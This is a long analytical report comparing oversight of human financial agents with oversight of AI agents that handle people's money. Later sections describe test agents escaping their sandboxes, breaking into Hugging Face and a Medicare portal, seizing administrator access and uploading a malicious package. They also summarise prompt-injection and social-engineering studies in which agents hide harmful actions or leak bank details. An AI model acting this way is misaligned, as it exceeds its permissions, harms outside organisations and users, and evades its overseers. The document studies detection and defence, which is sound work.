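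*Examining access to formal justice mechanisms for vulnerable older people* (Purser, Cockburn and Ulrick, 2020) draws on reported judgments about misused enduring powers of attorney and considers how lawyers, banks, care-home staff and home-care workers can help identify and prevent abuse.

A principal who still has capacity can report abuse herself. Cross and Williams describe a later Queensland study prompted by telephone calls to ADA Australia, an advocacy service, from many people distressed by what their human agents were doing and from worried third parties. Law students first analysed the calls, and the service then formed a research partnership with a university.

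One caller, whom the researchers call Alice, was living in a care home against her will. Her house and all her possessions were gone, and she had no information about her bank accounts. But she remembered the name of her bank, asked it for a new card and traced the money from the sale of her house. Although the care home disapproved, friends took her to her doctor, who confirmed that she had mental capacity. Her agents resigned, she revoked their authority, and she moved to a flat near her friends.

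Alice succeeded because she could remember, complain and persuade others to help. Somebody with advanced dementia could have done very little of this. However, Queensland's Adult Guardian could investigate only if Alice had lost capacity, and it was unclear whether she had when she first complained. No official ever assessed whether her agents had abused her financially, but in the end she did not need an investigation because she could dismiss them.

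Complaining did not help everyone who had capacity. A second caller, Mick, was living on $25 a week while his wife, who was also his agent, refused him access to their bank accounts. Two doctors supported his claim to have capacity. He wanted to discuss the couple's finances with her, preferably through a mediator, rather than take her to the tribunal. The advocates could not find a mediation service he could use and afford, and he died a few months later. Without the bank records, the advocates could not tell whether his wife had misused any money.

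Alice and Mick are like a user who discovers a problem with her AI agent and tries to correct it. If she can see the transactions and withdraw the agent's access, she can protect herself without proving that anyone did wrong. Noticing the problem may achieve little if she can do neither.

### Abuse that never reaches a file

These court files and telephone calls contain only abuse that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. Dalley, Gilhooly and colleagues (2017), in *Researching the financial abuse of individuals lacking mental capacity*, point out that people without capacity may not know that anyone is taking their money, let alone be able to report it.

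Ordinary surveys also often miss incapacitated principals, because they rely on people who can answer questions. A British survey of 2,111 people aged 66 and over found that 0.7% had experienced financial abuse by a relative, friend or care worker, but it excluded care home residents and people who lacked the capacity to take part. An American survey of 5,777 people over 60 put the figure at 5.2%.

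Even reported abuse may not reach a published judgment. In 2014–15 the Office of the Public Guardian received 1,970 reports of concern and carried out 743 full investigations. Lush dealt with 313 applications from the Public Guardian in 2014, and the sample from 2015 contains only 18 such applications. Although the years do not match exactly, researchers who read judgments see a small part of what officials see. The number of investigations also depends on official decisions. In 2014–15 it rose by 18% from the previous year, while the number of reports fell.

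Counting only the cases that outsiders notice can hide who is most at risk. Suppose that 1,000 principals have regular visitors and another 1,000 are isolated. Human agents abuse 20 of the principals with visitors, and outsiders notice half of these cases. Agents abuse 40 of the isolated principals, but outsiders notice only a quarter of these cases. Each group then has ten known cases, although isolated principals are twice as likely to be abused. McCawley's finding that abuse occurred regardless of age or living arrangements therefore does not show that all these groups face the same risk. She limited her conclusions to people who came to the tribunal's attention.

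The files also cannot supply the chance of detection that the deterrence model needs, because they include only the cases that outsiders noticed. If the 60 suspected cases in Queensland came from 120 cases of abuse, outsiders noticed half of them, but if they came from 6,000, outsiders noticed only 1%.

### A survey and an official rate

Researchers have studied Social Security's representative payees more closely. After the case of the payee with 146 beneficiaries, Congress ordered an inquiry into how payees were using the money. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on scientific questions, reported the results in *Improving the Social Security Representative Payee Program* (2007).

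Interviewers spoke to more than 5,000 payees and about 2,500 beneficiaries. The survey covered a population of about 3.5 million payees, made up of individuals who served fewer than 15 people and organisations that charged no fee and served fewer than 50. Almost 95% of beneficiaries were satisfied or very satisfied with their payee, and about 86% of payees said they were in touch with the beneficiary at least weekly. The Council concluded that most payees performed their duties well.

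In 2001 a senior Social Security official told Congress that misuse occurred in less than 0.01% of cases. For the Council's study, misuse meant spending a beneficiary's money on something other than that person's use and benefit, so an unwise purchase for the beneficiary did not count.

Beneficiaries' satisfaction is weak evidence about such misuse, because a beneficiary who has enough to eat and likes her payee may not know that her savings are shrinking. The survey also missed the people whom the interviewers could not find. In nine cases the payee did not know where the beneficiary was and the interviewers could not find out, but the agency was still paying the benefits. The Council estimated from these cases that nearly $54 million a year went to payees who did not know where their beneficiaries were. Nine cases are few for a national estimate, and some of the payees may have been saving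 the money.

### How reports and forms failed to reveal misuse

The official rate was low partly because staff did not record misuse they learned of. The National Research Council's *Defining and Discovering Misuse* (2007) explains that documenting a typical case took at least ten hours and that staff had no incentive to do it. Many also believed that the agency's inspector general, who investigates fraud, would ignore cases below a certain amount, most often $20,000. It was easier to call the money an overpayment, or to appoint a new payee and record that the agency had found a "more suitable" one. The next office to consider the former payee might then not know about the suspicion.

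Every payee also had to complete an annual accounting form, showing how much of the benefits they had spent on a few broad categories. Staff said the forms had revealed very little misuse in more than 30 years. The agency printed the total benefits on the form before sending it out, so a dishonest payee could invent amounts that added up to the right number.

The agency approved one form that showed benefits of $26,102, although the payee claimed to have spent more than twice that, $58,596 on food and housing and $1,523 on other things. The Council concluded that a form would pass as long as the spending roughly matched or exceeded the benefits. This check might catch a payee who failed to account for some of the money, but not one who claimed to have spent more than the benefits.

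Other forms contained evidence that the agency could have used. The Council reviewed forms for 100 people who had received large lump sums. On the back of one, a daughter acting as payee wrote that her parent had used a $70,687 payment to give her at least $40,000 for her debts and a house. Other relatives had received $17,000. The Council called this "patently a case of misuse", but the agency had not labelled any payee in the group a misuser. Another payee reported saving $13,000 of a lump sum. The next year's form showed the previous year's savings as zero, and the agency approved it.

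The agency stored the forms only as images, so nobody could search them for missing savings or impossible totals. Clerks reviewed each form as it arrived, and about 60% needed no further action. About 28% of the old forms the inspector general asked to see were unavailable. Better record-keeping by the payee would not have solved these problems.

The annual form failed because nobody compared it with bank statements or receipts. A deployer could make the same mistake with an AI agent by asking it for a monthly summary and checking only that the spending matched the user's budget, a check that would miss a mistaken payment to a real company.

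### Auditing the payees most at risk

*New Approaches to Detect Misuse* (2007) describes how the National Research Council's committee then tried to find misuse without waiting for complaints. The committee studied known misusers, spoke to staff and chose 15 possible warning signs, including a criminal conviction, living apart from the beneficiary, serving four or more people and changing address at least three times in two years. It scored more than 5,000 payees, giving one point for each sign, and found 288 with high scores.

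It could not afford to examine them all, so it chose 99 in six states with many high scorers. Each payee received a certified letter demanding that they come to an interview and bring financial records. A financial expert and a social scientist questioned the payee together, and the committee reviewed their findings. Four payees could not be traced and 19 failed to appear, which left 76.

The committee found misuse in 16 of 76 cases (21%) and no misuse in 43. The other 17 were uncertain, often because the payee had few or no records. One payee charged each beneficiary $25 a month for his services. Another kept the beneficiary's money in her own account and tracked the balance "in her head". A woman who looked after three elderly people pooled their benefits and used the money to support the whole household, including herself.

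Of the 99 payees, 96 had already taken part in the national survey. Its general questions about their duties had not revealed the misuse that auditors found when they asked about specific withdrawals and bank accounts.

The results differed considerably by type of payee:

| Type of payee | Audited | Misuse | Uncertain | No misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed guardians and similar | 36 | 2 (6%) | 7 | 27 |
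| People running group homes | 17 | 7 (41%) | 4 | 6 |
| Others | 23 | 7 (30%) | 6 | 10 |

Court-appointed payees often kept good records because state courts required them, and the committee thought that the courts, rather than Social Security, were keeping these payees accountable. Another possible explanation is that the scoring selected some low-risk professionals, since a lawyer who acts for several unrelated people gets points for being a nonrelative, living elsewhere and serving many beneficiaries, none of which suggests dishonesty. People who ran group homes had a conflict of interest because they controlled the residents' benefits and also charged the residents for room and board.

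### How far the 0.2% estimate can be trusted

The Council estimated that more than 40,000 payees had many of the characteristics associated with misuse. It thought investigating them would probably find about 7,000 misusers and another 7,000 uncertain cases. The 7,000 misusers are only about 0.2% of the 3.5 million payees in the survey population, but that is at least 20 times the official rate.

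The estimate is uncertain, partly because 23 of the 99 payees were missing. The rate among the 99 could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the missing payees had misused money, to 39%, if all of them had. The committee chose its six states because they had many high scorers rather than to represent the country. The agency's records were often wrong, and the committee counted missing information as zero, so some risky payees probably received low scores.

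The 0.2% also excludes any misuse among payees with low scores, whom the committee did not audit. The committee warned that the 76 cases could not be used to estimate what percentage of all payees were misusers. Mothers of young children made up more than half of all payees and were the largest group among the known misusers, but the 15 warning signs would not identify them. The true rate could therefore be higher, but the audit provides no way to estimate by how much.

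Representative payees differ from agents under powers of attorney. A principal chooses her own agent and may give him control of everything she owns, whereas Social Security appoints the payee, who manages only the benefits. More than half of the beneficiaries are children, and payees must at least file an annual form. The 0.2% therefore does not estimate how many human agents abuse powers of attorney. The audit is more useful as evidence about detection, because trained auditors could find misuse in a programme where complaints and forms had produced an official rate close to zero.

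### Why a clean sample may mean little

The inspector general had also audited randomly chosen payees about whom nobody had complained. One review covered 275 payees serving 359 beneficiaries. The auditors confirmed that all the beneficiaries existed and concluded that the needs of 356 were met, but reached no conclusion about the other three. Thirteen payees had broken the agency's rules, for example by handing over the benefits instead of managing them. The auditors found no misuse.

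A result of zero is unsurprising in a sample this small. If 0.2% of payees misuse money, each randomly chosen payee has a 99.8% chance of not being a misuser. The chance that a sample of 275 contains no misusers at all is:

0.998²⁷⁵ ≈ 0.58

The inspector would therefore find no misuse about 58% of the time, even if he recognised every case in the sample. If he recognised only half of them, he would find none about 76% of the time. He would need to audit about 1,500 payees to have a 95% chance of including at least one misuser.

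Finding no misuse among 275 payees rules out a very high rate, because that result would be extremely unlikely if 5% of payees were misusers. But at the 95% confidence level, the result is compatible with any rate up to about 1.1%, which is more than 100 times the official rate.

The inspector general had carried out other reviews of about 250 payees each, apparently without ever finding misuse. If the rate of misuse were 0.2%, the chance of finding none would fall to about 14% over four such reviews, or 1,000 payees in all. Repeatedly finding none could mean that the rate was lower, or that the inspectors were not asking the questions that would reveal misuse. The committee instead pointed to the sampling. It was not surprised that small random samples had never found a case, and concluded that the inspector general's method did not detect misuse.

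The same calculation applies to a company that checks its AI agent by reviewing a random sample of users' accounts. If a fault affects one user in 500, a sample of 275 accounts will more often than not include no affected user. Among 10,000 users, about 20 could still be losing money.

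## How closely users watch AI agents and who notices failures

A company has less need to sample accounts if users of its AI agent check the work themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures on how often users do this. Most of the figures are for coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer. Many users of coding agents are software developers, who can judge the work if they look at it, so they ought to supervise better than the man with the grocery orders or the shopkeeper with the tax return.

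### Approving, interrupting and letting the agent run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two datasets from late 2025 and early 2026. The first covers whole sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) made by agents that thousands of customers had built on Claude. The researchers could not link these calls into sessions.

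Claude Code then asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the setting. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often. They stopped the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between the user's message and its next stop.)

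Anthropic thinks users begin by approving every step and, as they gain experience, switch to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and less intervention can be reasonable. Among its own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. However, the figures on experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study must have started about five a day, and such enthusiasts may have differed from other users from the beginning.

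Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of vigilance. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so many of these users were probably at the keyboard waiting for a result. People are unlikely to wait like this while an agent renews a magazine subscription.

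In the wider sample of tool calls, about 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%). Claude made these classifications, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking them against the underlying data. The true level of supervision could be higher, because a customer's employees may review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see them.

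Even 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions. And a reversible action does harm if nobody reverses it.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half the tool calls, and finance for at most a few per cent. One group of agents traded cryptocurrency with little human direction, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. The study did not examine agents that manage money for people with dementia. Its best data come from users who chose the agent, understand its work and can stop it with a keystroke, so the data are not evidence of how closely anyone watches an agent that pays an incapacitated person's bills.

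Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic counts these questions as a kind of oversight, but somebody has to answer them. A woman with dementia might ignore a question about her care-home invoice, or agree to whatever the AI agent proposed. If the agent waits for her answer, the bill goes unpaid and the care home will eventually complain, but nobody has any reason to complain if she agrees to something she doesn't understand.

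### How many dangerous actions people catch

By August 2026 Anthropic had concluded that asking for permission was not working well. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 50 were bad, a user who rejected only the bad ones would still approve 98%. Users push back more on larger questions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. But a quarter of interactive sessions now start with permission checks bypassed.

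Anthropic ran an experiment to measure how often people refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve it. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, a permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

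Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which a second automated system checks each action before it happens, on the same commands. The system blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and let 116 through. The testers caught six of those 116, but would have caught about 16 if they and the system had missed commands independently. The difference is probably too large to be chance, and may mean that some commands were hard for both people and the system to recognise. This gives less reason to expect people to catch the commands that an automated check misses.

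The experiment is limited because the testers had no projects of their own at risk. A person asked to approve a large transfer from her own savings would presumably check more carefully. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing permission prompts with its own product. The decline over a session may still apply to household payments, which are also repetitive.

Suppose an AI agent asks for approval every month before paying $300 for an alarm that the user no longer needs. If the user has a 13.6% chance of catching the mistake each time, it lasts a little over seven months on average and costs about $2,200. At 5%, it lasts 20 months and costs $6,000, the same as when the only safeguard was an occasional visitor. The real loss could be larger, because the calculation assumes the same chance every month, and a user who approved the payment in March is likely to find it familiar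 in April and miss the mistake again.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions from accounts whose owners had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

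Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August, and in October Anthropic announced that most of its other apps would follow. Auto mode can stop an action that no person has noticed. Inside Anthropic, it blocked an agent that had been asked to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to use a role with full administrative control. A human agent who is supposed to pay one bill but tries to take over the whole bank account is overreaching in a similar way, and usually nobody is there to stop them.

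Claude Code's check is much less suited to catching small mistakes with money. It targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. A $300 payment to a company the household has paid for years would probably look routine. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, which helps only if the user can judge the request.

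### The attack on Hugging Face

When nobody supervises an AI agent, its failures have to be discovered some other way. Several serious failures in 2026 happened during tests in which the developer was the principal. In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents with some of the usual safeguards switched off, inside a sandbox meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, apparently to find answers to the test.

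Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company used a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. Staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and could see that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but they did not know which model it was or who was running it.

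OpenAI did not know either that its own agents were behind the attack. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI staff to unusual activity in the company's own research systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected, and wrote to warn Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face, which had been investigating the same attack, had already done so.

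Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers. But OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI, not from anything Hugging Face had published, and the investigators would presumably have found the credentials and written to Hugging Face anyway. Hugging Face's vigilance mattered more for its own protection, because it had closed the weaknesses and begun replacing credentials before OpenAI knew of the connection.

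OpenAI also had earlier chances to notice. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared software store and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network. Staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the software store crashed it.

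This time, after finding that agents had taken administrator-level control of the store, staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way to the internet. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood what the agents' messages to one another meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The staff on call on 27 June did notice the warning and look into it, but they misjudged how serious it was.

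Social Security's staff had also not treated the daughter's note about her parent's benefits as evidence of misuse. In both cases the evidence reached an employee whose job was to look at it. The OpenAI staff were also experts examining their own company's systems, which suggests that supervision can fail even when the principal has skill, authority and a working alarm.

### Older incidents that nobody had noticed

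On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing stored records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff checked 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By 24 July, they had found six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April.

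The instructions for these tests said the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the test environment. In most of the runs, the models treated real companies' systems as part of a simulated exercise. One of the three models stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, while another continued.

Anthropic could at first reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code. PyPI's automatic defences removed it after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 systems. The removal did not lead anyone to Anthropic, which learned of the incident only from its own records.

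A random check would probably also have missed these incidents. Six of the 141,006 runs were affected, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of including any of them.

OpenAI found an older break-in in Australia when it searched its records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on government documents. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI told the Australian authorities by email that it had no evidence the agent had seen patients' records. The company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing the records of billions of agent runs.

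The Australian government had not noticed the breach. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it "might not have been discovered" if the company had not reported it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. That number could grow, because OpenAI's review would reach back to November 2025, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

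Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they misuse the internet. The week before the hearing, this allowed OpenAI to alert the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, a report by the Kenyan broadcaster KBC.

### What the incidents have in common

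Records existed in all four cases. The difference was in when somebody looked at them:

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | How long before the developer knew | Were there records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | The victim | 9 days from the first break-in | Yes, at both companies |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | The developer, searching old records | Up to 54 days | Yes |
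| Anthropic's tests | From April | The developer, searching old records | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | Yes |
| New South Wales | Around the start of October | The developer, through live monitoring | No more than 48 hours | Yes |

Hugging Face's records were detailed enough to reconstruct most of the attack. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later investigation, which recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days by combining Hugging Face's own logs with logs that the agents had left on a system they were using. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight and has a reason to show that it has fixed the problem, but the quick discovery of the New South Wales incident gives the estimate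 some support.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists 44 cases in which an AI agent acted clearly against its user's intention. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if anyone had applied it.

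Some of that result follows from how METR found the cases. An agent that successfully erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. Of the 44 cases, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from documents that Anthropic and OpenAI had published, and two from companies that asked to remain anonymous. None came from a user's complaint or an outsider's report. Like the English court judgments, the catalogue contains only what somebody noticed and reported, and nearly all of its reports came from developers or testers.

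In the incidents of 2026, one discovery led to many more, which is an advantage AI agents have over a careless son with a power of attorney. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing incidents after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic searched its records because of what had happened at OpenAI. Organisations that had noticed nothing learned of intrusions because another company's security team had been alert and two developers had then looked for similar cases. The first report therefore also helped people who had dealings with a competitor, whereas in the earlier example of the bill-paying agent with 10,000 users, a report could help only customers of the same company.

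Such a search can be expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. A huge company under pressure from several governments may do that after its agents have broken into public websites. It is much less certain that the deployer of a household bill-paying service would search as thoroughly after one complaint about an alarm.

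### When the only person who loses is the principal

The principals in these incidents were developers running tests, who resemble the inattentive principal more than the incapacitated one. They had full records, expert staff and the power to stop the agents at any time, yet in two of the four cases they took weeks or months to find out what had happened. An ordinary household would have fewer of these advantages, and a person with dementia living alone might have none.

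The tests are a poor guide to how often an AI agent working in someone's home would go wrong, because the models ran without many of the safeguards that companies put on their products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products could reduce a model's tendency to break into systems by a factor of more than 100. The incidents are better evidence about detection, because the developers could have read the records whether or not the safeguards were on.

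Even so, this kind of harm is easier to detect. The agents crashed a server, took over administrator accounts and entered other organisations' systems, all of which companies pay security teams to look for. Hugging Face was the victim, so it had good reason to investigate, and it could see that something was wrong without knowing what instructions OpenAI had given its agents.

An AI agent that overpays a supplier on behalf of a woman with dementia sets off none of these alarms, and neither the supplier nor the bank has much reason to object. In the test incidents, the outsiders who were harmed could also notice the failure and had their own reason to complain, though even some of them noticed nothing. When only the principal loses money, there are no harmed outsiders to notice or complain.

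A count of who noticed the 2026 incidents would be misleading, because incidents that harm someone other than the user are easier to find. An AI agent could cause small losses to its own users much more often than it breaks into other companies, without any list of incidents showing this.

A developer that finds such a loss must still tell somebody who can act on it. OpenAI waited 29 days after documenting the Medicare breach before it emailed the Australian authorities. Kwon said the company had wanted to establish more of the facts first. According to Information Age's timeline, the email then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for security tips from the public, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email was sent. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did have cybersecurity staff who checked that inbox every day.

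A woman with dementia has no such staff. If the deployer of her AI agent discovers that the agent has been overpaying, the natural step is to email her. She may not understand the message, and if the agent also manages her email, it may file the warning before any person reads it. Her daughter would learn of the mistake only if the deployer had the daughter's address and permission to write to her.

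## Experiments on AI agents manipulated by third parties

An AI agent that manages a woman's email reads messages from anyone who has her address, including people who want her money. A stranger who wants to steal from her through a human agent has to deceive that agent, but with an AI agent it may be enough to write something that the agent will read.

### How another party's text becomes an instruction

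A language model receives the user's goal, the deployer's standing instructions and any web page or email the agent has opened as one long sequence of text. Labels usually mark where each part came from, and developers train models to obey the user rather than the web page. But the model has to apply this ranking each time, and it sometimes fails to do so.

Suppose an AI agent opens a plumber's invoice to find out how much to pay, and someone has added a sentence directing the money to a different account. The agent should treat that sentence as a suspicious part of the document. If it mistakes the sentence for an instruction from its principal, it will send the money to the thief.

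Outsiders can influence an AI agent in three main ways:

- Prompt injection: someone places text where the agent will read it, intending to make the agent follow them instead of its principal.
- Persuasion: a stranger, or a stranger's own AI agent, talks to the agent and obtains something through argument, urgency or a false claim of authority.
- Shaping a choice: a seller words a product description so that the agent is more likely to pick that product. The agent is still doing what its principal asked, so there is no foreign instruction to detect.

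A genuine message can also request more than the principal has permitted. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) distinguishes between who sent a message, whether its claims are supported, and whether the principal has permitted what it requests. For example, an agent that confirms an email announcing higher fees came from the care home still doesn't know whether the fees have gone up, or whether it may pay them out of savings.

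### A competition with 464 attackers

Some of the best evidence on prompt injection comes from competitions that pay people to defeat AI agents. The security company Gray Swan ran one with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes, offering $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

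In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. In one, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and a marketing message in the inbox contains the attacker's text. When the attack works, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, so the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

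About 3% of all attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. More capable models were only slightly more resistant on average, and that difference could be due to chance. Agents that used tools for tasks such as shopping, finance and running a home were more vulnerable (4.8%) than coding agents (2.5%).

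These rates understate the danger to a principal who never checks, because they leave out most of the harmful actions that the agent's final message revealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the test for concealment. For Opus 4.5, about a quarter did. An attentive user might have caught the rest, but a woman with dementia would probably catch none of them, so her risk is better measured by the rate of all harmful actions, concealed or not.

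*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. About 3.4% of the attempts succeeded. Per user session, the success rate was 27.1% when attackers used material from third parties and 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly. Because these higher figures are per session, comparing them with the later competition's results doesn't show that agents became eight times safer in a year.

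### Strangers who talk to the agent

A stranger may not need hidden text to manipulate an agent that will do what he asks. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to cause trouble for a handful of agents that had their own email accounts, memory and access to a computer. Each agent had an owner who could change its permissions. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

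The agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners, unless the requests looked obviously harmful. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails after he claimed to be short of time, though most had nothing to do with him, and then sent him the contents of nine. Another agent managed a mailbox where the researchers had planted an email containing a fictional owner's bank account and social security numbers. It refused a direct request for the social security number but later passed on the whole email, including both numbers.

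The agents also refused some requests. One declined to arrange a meeting with its owner because the request seemed suspicious, although it revealed the owner's private email address in the process. Others refused to help forge an email or rejected attempts to manipulate them. Shapira and colleagues looked for weaknesses and did not estimate how often they occur, so their cases show that a stranger can obtain a principal's bank details in this way, but not how likely this is.

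Boots measured the effect of appealing to an earlier agreement. An AI agent first agreed to give another agent limited help with a briefing document. The second agent later asked for something the user had not authorised, such as releasing the document. In half of the matched cases, it also cited the earlier agreement as a reason to comply. With this appeal, unauthorised requests by the first agent rose from 43.3% to 96.7%, even though its permissions had not changed.

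The agent's judgments about the evidence in the document remained sound, so a relative who checked only whether the agent had its facts right would have missed the problem. The experiment ran to 1,260 episodes but used a single small model, Qwen3-4B, and two fictional tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current models. Boots also counted attempted actions, which a separate permission check could have blocked.

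Newer models can do much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests released with the model, describes a test in which an agent doing a browsing task finds a simulated message board, where messages encourage it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, followed such instructions in 52% of cases. GPT-6 Astra looked at the board and sometimes interacted with it, but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

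### Sellers who shape what the agent chooses

A seller's influence on an agent is harder to measure than a prompt injection's. An agent that sends money to a thief has clearly failed, but one that buys a $30 kettle when another costs $25 may have chosen the better kettle. Researchers therefore build simulated markets, where they can hold the products constant and vary what the sellers do.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents representing restaurants compete for orders from AI agents representing customers. The restaurants' agents can use psychological persuasion, false credentials or prompt injection, and the experiments compare these tactics in markets with more and less competition. The experiments also test whether an agent favours an offer because of its position in the list.

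*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a different arrangement, with six sellers, one platform and a shopping agent that buys for many consumers, in simulations of 20,000 rounds each. The sellers decide how strongly to slant their product descriptions, and the platform decides how much a seller's payment improves its ranking. The agent therefore chooses from a list that both the sellers and the platform have influenced, and one of these parties may also have deployed the agent.

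Even a small bias is enough to make slanted wording worthwhile for a seller. Suppose an agent chooses among six equally good products, each with a one-in-six chance of being picked. One seller's wording raises its chance to one in three, and its product costs $5 more than the others. The wording then adds about 83 cents to the average order. Across 10,000 orders a week, customers lose about $8,300, but no bank statement shows a payment that a visitor would question.

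### Newer models and added safeguards

Developers have made agents considerably more resistant to injection in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives results for 1,130 of the strongest attacks from a later round of Gray Swan's competition. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 0.5% against the previous version, Opus 4.8. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

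OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 attacks and reports that 15 attempts defeated GPT-6 Astra 8.5% of the time. This set was apparently harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on it was 27.0%, so the results do not show that Astra is four times as vulnerable as Opus 5. In OpenAI's own automated tests, the failure rate per injection attempt fell from 3.77% with Sol to 0.21% with Astra.

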